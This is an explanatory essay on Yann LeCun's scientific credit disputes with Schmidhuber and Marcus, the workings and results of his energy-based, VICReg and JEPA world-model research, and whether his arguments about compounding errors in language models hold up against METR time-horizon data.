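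These predecessors were easy to miss, even for Schmidhuber. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, Schmidhuber (2013) describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment", and he revised the timeline for three months in response to comments from experts, including Fukushima, Linnainmaa, Werbos and LeCun. Yet it has no entry for Waibel or Zhang. It goes straight from the Neocognitron to LeCun, whom Schmidhuber credits with applying backpropagation to Fukushima's layers in 1989.

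By 2022 he had added Waibel and reduced LeCun's part to "improvements", but his account of convolutional networks still didn't mention Zhang. He had also found that Yamaguchi and colleagues used the method of taking the largest value in 1990, before Weng. If a specialist looking for forgotten predecessors took this long to find them, LeCun's failure to cite them in 1989 is weak evidence of bad faith.

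Marcus also complains about LeCun's public image. References in a technical paper don't settle that complaint, because few readers of a newspaper profile will look up a conference paper from 1989. LeCun does not write the headlines, but he could correct them more often, and Marcus is entitled to say so. LeCun has also not always engaged with Marcus on the substance. In *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?*, Marcus quotes an interview in which LeCun dismissed him as a psychologist who had "never contributed anything to AI". Marcus calls this false and points to his published work on neural networks.

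### The quarrel over world models and JEPA

The dispute started again in 2022, when LeCun published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a long position paper about machines that plan using a learned model of the world. Its central proposal is JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of missing data instead of the data itself. The paper offers a way to fit its ideas together. LeCun wrote in the prologue that other people had already formulated almost all of those ideas and that he claimed priority for none of them.

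Schmidhuber responded with a critique claiming that the paper "rehashes but does not cite essential work of 1990-2015". LeCun told ZDNET, in *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, that Schmidhuber "always does" add comments, and that the paper cited one of Schmidhuber's articles. In July LeCun replied on OpenReview, a site where researchers discuss papers. DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*, an essay on the history of world models, quotes him as not wanting "a sterile dispute about who invented" what. LeCun said that differentiable world models came from early work in optimal control, and that Michael Jordan, Bernard Widrow, Paul Werbos and others had used neural networks to learn them in the late 1980s, before Schmidhuber.

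LeCun made the same case on LinkedIn in April 2026, after someone complained that he had left Schmidhuber out of a lecture at Brown University. "I did not 'invent' world models, and neither did Juergen," he wrote, adding, "Ideas are a dime a dozen."

LeCun has the stronger case on world models in general. Schmidhuber relies on a technical report of February 1990, in which one network learns to predict the environment and another uses those predictions to choose actions. cybertronai's *flip-flop*, a modern reconstruction of an experiment from that report, also lists a conference version from the same year and a revision that November. Derrick Nguyen and Widrow published a journal article in April 1990, two months after Schmidhuber's report, about a network that learned to back up a truck by first learning how the truck responds to steering. But they had already presented their work on the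 truck at a conference in June 1989.

Others were also developing the idea independently. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, Thrun et al. (1990) trained a network to predict its environment, chained copies of it together to improve a plan, and tested the method on a robotics task and pole balancing. This looks like another of Merton's multiples. Schmidhuber may still have been the first to call a predicting neural network a "world model", as he claims, but that is a much smaller achievement than having the idea.

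He has a stronger case on JEPA. In a March 2026 note, he called it "essentially identical" to Predictability Maximization (PMAX), a method that he and his student Daniel Prelinger described in 1992. PMAX uses two networks that receive different but related inputs, such as the left and right views of a scene. Each network forms an internal summary of its input, and training makes one summary predictable from the other. The easiest way to achieve this would be for both networks to always output the same constant, which would be useless, so PMAX also trains each network to keep information about its own input in its summary. JEPA has to deal with the same problem, which researchers now call collapse.

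LeCun responded with a joke, in a post that the Lifeboat Foundation's *The 2022 JEPA is essentially the 1992 PMAX* reproduces. He wrote that in high school he had written down f(x) = 0, that every theory is a special case of it, and that he had therefore invented everything. The joke has a serious point, that a vague enough idea will resemble almost anything that comes later, but PMAX specified the two networks, the quantity to predict and a safeguard against collapse, and Prelinger tested it. Schmidhuber says that it beat an earlier method called IMAX on a stereo vision task, and that Michal Valko, who led the team behind a well-known 2020 method of the same family, has listed its similarities to much later work.

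IMAX is also a problem for Schmidhuber. Suzanna Becker and Hinton had already developed it to train two networks, each given a different view of a scene, to agree on what the views have in common. If credit goes to whoever had the earliest version of an idea, Hinton deserves some of the credit for PMAX.

PMAX, the 1992 method, ran on very small networks, and the recent JEPA models prevent collapse in other ways. DeSegur estimates the gap in computing power at roughly four orders of magnitude and notes that Schmidhuber's group never developed PMAX into a system for controlling machines. These differences are good reasons to credit LeCun's teams with their own results, but they don't explain why, as DeSegur reports, four JEPA papers from 2023 to 2026 all leave out PMAX. Ignorance could have excused the omission in early 2022, but not after Schmidhuber made his complaint public. LeCun did disclaim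 priority, but that doesn't replace citing the closest earlier work.

### What counts as inventing something?

Most of the disagreement comes from people using different standards of credit. If credit goes to whoever had the idea first, Fukushima deserves it for the convolutional network, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams have the best claim to the version that learns by backpropagation. By this standard, LeCun gets very little credit, and JEPA looks like a descendant of PMAX and IMAX.

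If the credit belongs to whoever built the first working system, the answer depends on what the system had to do. Fukushima trained the Neocognitron to recognise handwritten digits. Waibel's network used backpropagation to recognise speech sounds, and Zhang's used it to recognise characters. LeCun was not the first to do any of these things, and he has a good claim only if "working" means coping with messy data from outside the laboratory, such as badly written zip codes.

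LeCun's strongest claim to credit is for the first useful application of convolutional networks, his group's check reader. Neither Schmidhuber nor Marcus names an earlier convolutional network in everyday commercial use. The credit for the reader belongs to a large team, including the NCR engineers who built it into machines.

Convolutional networks became widely adopted with AlexNet. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton deserve most of the credit for that, along with Fei-Fei Li's team, who assembled the ImageNet photographs. DanNet's developers deserve a share for first showing that the method could win contests, although fewer people followed those contests. LeCun did not help create either network, but both built on the convolutional networks his group had kept improving.

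Each side tends to prefer the standard that favours it. LeCun says that showing how to make ideas work is "what really matters", which strengthens his claim against those of Fukushima and Schmidhuber. Applied consistently, that standard would also shift some of the credit for convolutional networks from him to the people who made them work on large photographs. Schmidhuber emphasises who had the idea first when the subject is JEPA, but speed and contest victories when it is DanNet. In 2013 he himself described the best networks for images as combinations of "two ancient concepts". DanNet improved on LeCun's networks in roughly the way that LeCun's had improved on the Neocognitron.

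Researchers have usually sided with whoever made an idea work. In 2016 Schmidhuber interrupted a talk by Ian Goodfellow on generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by setting two networks against each other. Schmidhuber said he had done similar work much earlier, but most researchers took Goodfellow's side, according to Analytics India Magazine. Giving credit this way is reasonable as a reward for work, but it makes for poor history because it leaves out people who had an idea before computers were powerful enough for it.

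LeCun's persistence probably made more difference than his originality. If he had gone into another field in 1987, convolutional networks trained by backpropagation would still have existed, because Waibel and Zhang were building them. It is much less certain that anyone else would have spent the next ten years turning them into a commercial product and then kept working on them through the 2000s.

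### Prizes and the Matthew effect

In 1968 Merton coined the term "Matthew effect" for the tendency of famous scientists to get too much credit for new work and unknown ones too little. The name comes from a line in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. Merton's own paper was an example, because it relied heavily on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates, and he later admitted that she should have been a co-author.

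Papers that mention the history of convolutional networks in passing show how loosely people assign credit:

- *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) names the Neocognitron as apparently the earliest one.
- *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives LeCun's 1989 network as the first with multiple layers, with roots in the Neocognitron.
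- *CNN Architecture Comparison for Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) also describes the Neocognitron, but calls LeCun's 1998 network the first deep one.
- *DRL* (2021), a review of learning methods for robots, credits "Bengio's group with LeCun" with introducing them.

The last of these is wrong, in the way Merton would have predicted. Bengio co-wrote the 1998 paper but not the 1989 papers. LeCun's six co-authors from 1989, who are much less famous, are not mentioned.

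The Matthew effect cannot explain how LeCun first came to be associated with convolutional networks. In 1989 he was two years past his doctorate, while Fukushima was an established scientist who had received a Japanese government award in 1985. LeCun's group benefited from Bell Labs' reputation, publication in English and error rates that others could try to beat. Fame probably mattered more after 2012, when journalists wanted to know who was behind deep learning and a short list of names was convenient. People who win one major prize also tend to win others. LeCun and Manyika note that the three Turing laureates later received the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The laureates shared it with four other people, who did not include Fukushima.

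In 2021 the Franklin Institute, a science museum in Philadelphia, gave Fukushima a major American prize, the Bower Award, for "his invention of the first deep convolutional neural network". This is compatible with the Turing citation of two years earlier, which recognized the work that made such networks important rather than the original design.

ACM and the Franklin Institute conflict on one detail. ACM credited LeCun as the first to train a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, but the Franklin Institute describes Fukushima training the Neocognitron to read handwritten digits from zero to nine. Fukushima and two colleagues published such results in 1983, for a version that used supervised learning. ACM's statement is true only of networks trained by backpropagation.

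Anyone who trusts LeCun's views on AI because he "invented" convolutional networks should therefore trust them a little less. The better argument for his judgement is that he stuck with a method most of his field had rejected. The priority disputes don't affect that argument, because recognising someone else's good idea also takes judgement.

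## What has LeCun worked on since, and how well has it done?

Since the check reader, LeCun has worked mainly on how machines can learn from unlabelled images and video, and how they could plan using what they learn. His methods do well at recognising what is in pictures and videos. On small simulated robot tasks, they roughly match larger rivals with a fraction of the computing power. They have not yet done for the physical world what language models did for text, the goal he left Meta to pursue, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

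### Energy-based models

Most of this work builds on energy-based models, which LeCun and several colleagues set out in a 2006 tutorial. An energy-based model is a function F(x, y) whose output, called the energy, is low when x and y fit together and high when they don't. For example, if x is one second of video showing a rolling ball and y is a possible next second, the energy should be low if the ball keeps rolling and high if it vanishes. To make a prediction, a program searches for the y with the lowest energy. The check reader similarly chose the reading with the lowest total penalty.

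A language model gives probabilities instead. In principle, one can turn energies into probabilities with the formula

p(y | x) = exp(−F(x, y)) / Σ exp(−F(x, y′))

where the sum runs over every possible y′. For text, y′ is one of perhaps 100,000 words and parts of words, so the sum is easy. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and if each has 256 possible values, there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible images. No computer can add up that many terms. An energy-based model doesn't need the sum, because comparing two candidates takes only their two energies.

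But the sum is also useful. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the right answer lowers the total for the wrong ones. Energies have no such constraint, so if training only lowers the energy of real pairs, the network can succeed by giving every pair an energy of zero. It then can't distinguish a rolling ball from a vanishing one.

One solution is to train on mismatched pairs as well and raise their energy. LeCun's group at Bell Labs did this in 1993 to check signatures. Two copies of one network each processed a signature, and training pulled their outputs together for two genuine signatures and pushed them apart when one was a forgery. Researchers call such methods contrastive. They take a lot of computation for images, because an image can be wrong in so many ways, and LeCun came to prefer methods that need no wrong examples.

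### Collapse, and how VICReg prevents it

The signature checker compared representations, the lists of numbers a network produces to describe its inputs. The same approach works without labels. A program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for instance by cropping it differently and changing the colours. Training then makes the network give both copies similar representations, so it should learn to ignore the differences in crop and colour and keep what the copies share, such as the fact that both show a dog.

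The network can also succeed by collapsing, which means giving every image the same representation. This is another form of the flat energy problem. Schmidhuber's PMAX also had to avoid collapse.

VICReg, which Adrien Bardes, Jean Ponce and LeCun published in 2021, prevents collapse with two extra penalties. Suppose a batch contains n images. Z holds the representations of the first copies and Z′ those of the second, and each representation has d numbers. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

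L = λ s(Z, Z′) + μ [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + ν [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

- **Invariance:** s(Z, Z′) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z′ᵢ‖² is the average squared distance between the two copies of an image. Lowering it pulls them together.
- **Variance:** v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − σⱼ), where σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number across the batch. The penalty applies whenever a number varies too little from image to image, so the network can't give all images the same representation.
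- **Covariance:** c(Z) = (1/d) Σ Cov(j, k)², summed over all pairs of different numbers j and k. The penalty applies when two numbers rise and fall together, so the network can't fill the list with copies of one number.

The weights λ, μ and ν set the balance, and the three researchers used 25, 25 and 1. A batch of four images with two numbers each shows why both penalties are necessary:

| Representations of the four images | Variance penalty | Covariance penalty |
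|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) for every image | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.78 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The first network has collapsed completely. The second passes the variance test, but its second number repeats the first, so it can separate the images into only two groups. The third uses both numbers, so it can tell all four images apart.

Researchers usually test such a network by freezing it and training a simple classifier on its representations of labelled ImageNet photographs. VICReg scored 73.2%, level with another method from LeCun and his colleagues and about two points behind the best rival of the time. Its main attraction was that it avoided collapse in a way that was easy to understand, whereas several competitors relied on tricks that worked for unclear reasons.

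### How JEPA works

VICReg compares two versions of the same picture. JEPA, the design at the centre of LeCun's 2022 position paper, predicts one thing from another, such as the hidden part of a picture from the visible part or the next moment of a video from the last one. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the visible part x into a representation, s_x = Enc(x).
2. A second encoder turns the hidden part y into a representation, s_y = Enc′(y).
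3. A predictor estimates the second representation from the first, with the help of a latent variable z: ŝ_y = Pred(s_x, z).
4. The energy is the distance D between the estimate and the real thing.

In symbols,

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z)) and F(x, y) = min over z of E(x, y, z)

The latent variable z represents whatever x does not determine. When a car approaches a fork, z could be "left" or "right". Taking the minimum over z gives a low energy to a video of the car turning either way, because some value of z predicts it well. LeCun also wants to limit how much information z can hold. If z could describe the whole continuation, the predictor could produce it without using x, and every continuation would get a low energy.

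The best-known JEPA models simplify this part of the design. In the image version, z is the position of the missing patch, and in the robot versions it is the robot's action. Neither lets the model consider several possible outcomes of the same action, so LeCun's proposal for handling uncertainty remains largely untested.

LeCun avoids predicting pixels because, he argues, most details of a scene are unpredictable and unimportant. If a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, a network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the two futures, which shows a half-transparent ball on each side. It will do even worse on leaves moving in the wind. A JEPA encoder can omit the leaves from its representation, so the predictor doesn't have to predict them. JEPA has no decoder to turn its internal state back into an image, unlike the more common kind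 of world model that Oh (2026) describes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*.

Two experiments support LeCun on this point. The I-JEPA paper, which covers the image version, tested predicting pixels instead of representations. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 40.7%, even though the pixel version trained for longer. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, added a decoder to a robot model and trained it to redraw the scene too. Success at a pushing task fell from 96% to 86%. But both experiments modified systems designed not to predict pixels, so they don't rule out that a system designed to predict them would do as well.

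Leaving out whatever is hard to predict is also risky. Which way the ball rolls may be the one thing a robot needs to know, but an encoder could lower its prediction error by omitting it.

### Recognising images and videos

I-JEPA, published in 2023, hides several blocks of a photograph and predicts their representations from the rest. To avoid collapse, it uses a slow-moving average of the first encoder as its second encoder, instead of training the second directly. This works, but Maes and colleagues note that such tricks do not generally minimise any well-defined quantity, which makes it hard to know when they will fail.

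LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, replaces the moving average with a penalty called SIGReg. The penalty pushes the representations of a batch to follow a bell curve in every direction. This is hard to check in hundreds of dimensions at once, so SIGReg picks random directions and measures how much the distribution of the representations along each one differs from a standard bell curve. If the network has collapsed, all the representations fall on the same point, so the difference and the penalty are large. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved that a cloud of points with the right shape in every direction has the right shape overall. SIGReg is stricter than VICReg, which checks only the spread of each number and the correlations between pairs.

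The results on ImageNet, all from simple classifiers trained on frozen networks, are:

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg (2021) | about 25 million | 1.3 million | 73.2% |
| I-JEPA (2023) | about 630 million | 1.3 million | 79.3% |
| LeJEPA (2025) | about 630 million | 1.3 million | 79% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 86.5% |

LeJEPA made training simpler and easier to understand but no more accurate than I-JEPA at this size. DINOv2 is much more accurate, but it trained on about a hundred times as many images, so the table can't show which method is better. DINOv2 came from the Meta laboratory that LeCun founded, although he was not one of its authors. Like JEPA, it learns by matching representations instead of redrawing pixels, so its success is good evidence for the general approach LeCun advocates, but weaker evidence for JEPA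 in particular.

V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, used the method to train an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder scored 77% on a test of recognising hand movements, such as pushing something from left to right, compared with about 51% for DINOv2, which was trained only on still images. On ImageNet it scored about a point lower than DINOv2. Training on video therefore made it much better at recognising motion and only slightly worse at recognising objects.

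Whether it understands physics is less clear. Researchers at Meta had tested an earlier version, V-JEPA, on pairs of videos, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing while behind a screen. V-JEPA picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on one set. On a harder set released in 2025, with more complex scenes, most of the models tested did about as well as guessing, while people got almost everything right.

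### Planning a robot's actions

To control a robot, a model has to predict what each action will do, so the V-JEPA 2 team trained an additional predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and the commands the arm had received. They then used it on arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. The arms picked up a cup and placed it elsewhere in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos, a world model from the chip maker Nvidia that generates video, took about four minutes and had a much lower success rate. This is the most direct comparison with a generative model, but V-JEPA 2's developers ran it, and they had to try several camera positions before finding one that worked.

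LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is far smaller. It has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder reduces each video frame to 192 numbers, and its predictor estimates the next 192 from the current ones and the robot's action. The loss has only two terms:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ SIGReg(Z)

Here z is a frame's representation rather than the latent variable of LeCun's original design. The first term is the prediction error, and the second prevents collapse. Nobody tells the model what the task is. It learns from recordings of actions and their results, and the user later gives it a picture of the desired outcome. It then plans like this:

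1. The encoder converts the current picture and the goal picture into representations.
2. The planner generates 300 random sequences of actions.
3. The predictor estimates where each sequence would lead, feeding each prediction back in to get the next one.
4. The planner scores every sequence by the squared distance between the predicted end state and the goal, ‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖².
5. It keeps the best 30, generates 300 new sequences similar to them, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds.
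6. The robot carries out the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

Its closest rivals are PLDM, which uses a version of the VICReg penalties and has seven terms in its loss, and DINO-WM, which avoids collapse by using a frozen copy of DINOv2 as its encoder. Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, list the success rates on four simulated tasks:

| Task | PLDM | DINO-WM | LeWorldModel |
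|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room (go through a door to a target) | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Reacher (move a two-jointed arm into position) | 78% | 79% | 86% |
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block into place) | 78% | 74% | 96% |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | 65% | 86% | 74% |
| Average | 79.5% | 84.8% | 85.8% |

LeWorldModel did worst on the easiest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that a scene with one dot and two rooms varies in too few ways to fill a bell curve in 192 dimensions, so SIGReg forces the encoder to distort the scene to fit that shape.

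LeWorldModel's narrow average lead over DINO-WM depends on DINO-WM's score on Push-T. Gao and Xu give that score as 74%, but it is 92% in another table in the LeWorldModel paper, possibly for a version that also received readings of the robot's own position. With 92%, DINO-WM's average would be about 89%, ahead of LeWorldModel. The two are best regarded as roughly equal, which is still impressive for LeWorldModel because DINO-WM depends on an encoder trained on more than a hundred million images.

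LeWorldModel's speed advantage is much clearer. It uses about 200 times fewer pieces of data than DINO-WM to represent each frame, and Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times faster, in under a second. Gao and Xu measured 33.7 seconds for LeWorldModel, but they may have timed a whole batch of test episodes, since fifty at 0.67 seconds each would take about that long.

In *AVL-JEPA*, other researchers (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retrained LeWorldModel and reproduced its success rates to within about two percentage points on every task.

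These are modest tasks, however. Each has its own model, trained on 10,000 or 20,000 recorded episodes of that task, and the goal is always a scene that occurred 25 time steps later in the same recording. LeCun also co-wrote the PLDM and DINO-WM papers, so the table mostly compares designs he worked on.

Generative world models have been tried much more widely than JEPA. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 papers that built world models that could serve as simulators. Only five used JEPA, while 100 generated video or similar data with the two leading techniques. The survey left out work that only learns representations, such as I-JEPA, and its counts don't measure how well each approach worked. But it also describes DreamerV3, which learns partly by reconstructing what it observes and trained reliably in more than 150 environments without manual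 adjustment. Dreamer needs a reward signal for each task and LeWorldModel doesn't, so they solve somewhat different problems, but no JEPA model has been shown to work across a comparable range of environments.

### Where these models fail

Small changes to the image can make LeWorldModel's plans fail. When Qiao and colleagues added random noise to the image of the current scene in the block-pushing task Push-T, success fell from 96.0% to 15.3%. Making the colours more vivid lowered it to 14.0%. The block and the goal stayed the same, so a model that had learned only the physics of pushing would not have been affected. Many neural networks are sensitive to noise, though, and the experiment does not show that a generative model would have done better.

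Qiao and colleagues trace the problem to the risk that an encoder drops information it needs. SIGReg and VICReg check that representations differ from one image to the next, but a network can pass that check by recording the colours and shapes in a scene without recording how actions change it. They call this a second kind of collapse. To prevent it, they train the network to infer which action caused the change between two representations, then continue training it on slightly noisy images. This raised success under noise to 81.5%. Some of the improvement may come from training on noisy images, but the model also did much better with vivid colours, which it had not been trained on.

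LeWorldModel, from LeCun's own group, also accumulates errors because it predicts each step from its own previous prediction. LeCun has criticised language models for a similar problem. Gao and Xu changed the predictor to estimate the result of a whole series of actions directly, which raised average success from 85.8% to 90.5% and halved planning time. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that LeWorldModel's planning works only over short horizons, and they suggest planning at several levels of detail, which LeCun proposed in 2022.

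The model is also harder to set up than its authors suggest. They describe the weight on SIGReg as the only setting that needs adjusting, but in their own tests the dropout rate, the share of units randomly switched off during training, also had a large effect. Success on Push-T was 96% with a dropout rate of 10%, 78% with no dropout and 67% with a rate of 50%. Without dropout, LeWorldModel did no better than PLDM.

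Problems like these are normal for a method this young, and outside groups fixed several of them within months, which suggests that the basic design is sound enough to improve. But the problems also show that the method is still far from producing a robot that can work in an ordinary kitchen, where the light changes and a task takes hundreds of steps.

### The paper of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun released a paper that compares a small text model with language models up to 660 times larger. The experiment measured something much narrower than coverage on the French site Numerama suggested. In *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, Cadot (2026) wrote that the paper claims a small, well-fed model forms a better picture of the world than a giant one, and quoted an enthusiast who concluded that LeCun had been right.

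In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) tested whether text models and image models represent the same things as similar. The hypothesis in the title is that they increasingly do as they get bigger, because they are learning about the same world. The main test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, it uses the representations of DINOv2, an image model, to find the ten most similar other pictures, and those of the text model to find the ten other captions most similar to the picture's own. If two of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the score for that picture is 0.2. The final score is the average over all the pictures.

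| Text model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| Next-word predictor trained on the same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Chance | | 0.01 |

The text JEPA did best, but it still shares fewer than two in ten neighbours with DINOv2. It also beat the language models when the researchers replaced DINOv2 with other image models, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of DINOv2.

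The text JEPA did well because of its training data. Each of the 940 million web images in the data came with three texts, the original caption and two descriptions that an AI system generated from the image. Training made the representations of texts about the same image more similar. The two researchers call such pairs "good views" because they describe the same scene in different words. A language model instead learns from the beginning and continuation of a single document, which share the author's style as well as the subject.

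The last comparison in the table is the most informative, because both models were the same size and used the same texts. The JEPA reached the next-word predictor's final score after 21.6 million training samples instead of 900 million, or about 42 times fewer. Each JEPA sample contained three texts, so the JEPA needed about 14 times less text. This is good evidence that grouping descriptions of the same scene is an efficient way to make text representations resemble image representations.

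The comparison with Qwen and Llama is less fair. Nobody trained them to match image models, and most of their training text doesn't describe pictures. The JEPA trained mainly on descriptions written by a system that could process images, so it indirectly got some information about images. In a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060 when the researchers used only the original captions and paraphrases of them. They also tuned the settings only for their own method. A fourth training run with a different setting scored 0.121, and including it lowers the JEPA's average to 0.168. Balestriero and LeCun disclose all of this.

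The paper includes no test of whether the small model can reason, answer questions, write programs or plan. The model needs a separate network to turn its representations into sentences. The language models in the comparison date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. These scores are almost no help in judging whether language models can lead to human-level intelligence, because a system could be excellent at mathematics and still group captions differently from DINOv2.

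The paper also proves that two JEPAs that learn separately about the same world, one from images and one from text, end up with the same representations except for a rotation, provided their training pairs connect the same underlying scenes. The proof assumes, among other things, a finite world, unlimited data and observations that fully reveal the scene. The researchers say none of their experiments meets the conditions exactly. The proof also doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun wants to use for robots.

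### Facebook's laboratory and the ICLR conference

LeCun may have influenced the field as much by organising research as by doing it. In 2013 he and Bengio founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), when it was still hard to get papers on neural networks into the established conferences. The conference posted submissions and reviews online for anyone to read and comment on, a system LeCun had argued for. ICLR is now one of the three leading conferences in machine learning, and other conferences have adopted much of its open reviewing.

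Later that year he set up Facebook AI Research, known as FAIR. By his account, he took the job on condition that its researchers could publish their work. FAIR also gave away a lot of software. PyTorch, released in 2017, became the standard tool for building neural networks in research, including at Meta's competitors. Later releases included the first Llama language model, the image model DINOv2, and Segment Anything, which outlines objects in pictures.

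Soumith Chintala, Adam Paszke and others wrote PyTorch, building on an older program called Torch. Two of Torch's three main developers had worked in LeCun's laboratory at New York University. LeCun's own contribution was to hire capable people, let them work on tools as well as papers, and persuade Facebook to give the results away. Facebook's money made that possible, and the company benefited when outsiders improved its software. Google had released its own tool, TensorFlow, in 2015, so free software for deep learning would have existed without him.

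LeCun stopped running FAIR at the start of 2018, and Segment Anything, DINOv2 and Llama all came out five years later under other managers. He still had influence as chief scientist, especially in arguing for openness, but he has said that he was only very indirectly involved in the first Llama and had no part in building its successors. Crediting him with everything FAIR produced would mean crediting him with a leading family of language models, a technology he considers a dead end.

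A similar caution applies to the JEPA papers, because other researchers led the work. Bardes led VICReg, Mahmoud Assran led I-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, and Lucas Maes and Quentin Le Lidec led LeWorldModel. LeCun set the overall direction and argued for it when most of the field was turning to language models. If JEPA succeeds, he will deserve credit for that choice, as he does for sticking with neural networks in the 1990s. The results so far show that the research programme is productive, but not that it will overtake the alternatives.

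## Are LeCun's arguments against language models sound?

LeCun's arguments are strongest against a program that learns only from text and writes its answer straight through without checking it. They are much weaker against the systems that companies sell in late 2026, which also learn from images, revise their work and run programs. LeCun has also narrowed his claims. In slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he listed "reasoning, planning, math" among the things language models were not good for. In October 2026, he told an audience in Seoul that their method excels at programming and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026).

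### Do errors compound?

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. LeCun's Harvard slides conclude from this that such models "are doomed". Suppose every token has the same probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is right only if no token does so:

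P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, meaning one token in a thousand is wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens about 0.005% of the time. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also cited a 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, who found that language models' accuracy at multiplication collapsed as the numbers got longer.

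The formula is correct, but it counts only fatal errors, after which no continuation could lead to a right answer. A model that writes "7 × 8 = 54" in the middle of a calculation has made a mistake, but if its next line is "that should be 56", the final answer can still be right. Suppose the model catches and repairs a share c of its errors. The formula becomes

P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

With the same e and 10,000 tokens, catching 99% of errors raises the chance of a right answer from 0.005% to 90%. That chance still falls exponentially as the answer gets longer, but at a hundredth of the rate.

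Testing each part of the work helps even more. Say a program consists of ten parts of 1,000 tokens each, and the model can test every part before starting the next. Each attempt at a part works 37% of the time, so the model needs 2.7 attempts per part on average, or about 27,000 tokens in total. If it could test only the finished program, it would need about 22,000 full attempts, or more than 200 million tokens. This approach requires a reliable test, which programmers can write for much of their code but nobody has for a business plan.

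### What the time horizons add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has measured how AI agents' success depends on task length. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents attempt the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

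*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a model wrote a million tokens during a 27-hour task, LeCun's formula would give it a 50% chance of success only if fewer than one token in a million were a fatal error. So either models almost never make fatal errors or they repair nearly all of their mistakes.

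Language models seem to manage longer tasks in large part because they can correct their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), written when the longest time horizons were still around two hours, attributed the growth in those horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes", along with better reasoning and use of tools. Long tasks also require continuity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour problems in a row would not count as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

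*Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, supports a version of LeCun's argument. Ord showed that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. The chance of success on a task of length t would then be (½)^(t/h), where h is the agent's time horizon. This is LeCun's curve with minutes in place of tokens, and it implies that an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete only a quarter of 54-hour tasks. But even if Ord is right, the curve doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of tasks agents can complete, because h keeps growing.

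Results on individual tasks also suggest that random slips are not the main cause of failure. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a constant error rate, it would complete each task at its horizon about half the time, and would succeed on all six runs for only about one such task in 64. But METR found that on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It apparently lacked some skill or knowledge needed for the tasks it always failed. Averaging over a mixture of possible and impossible tasks can produce a smooth decline in the success rate even when few of the failures are due to chance.

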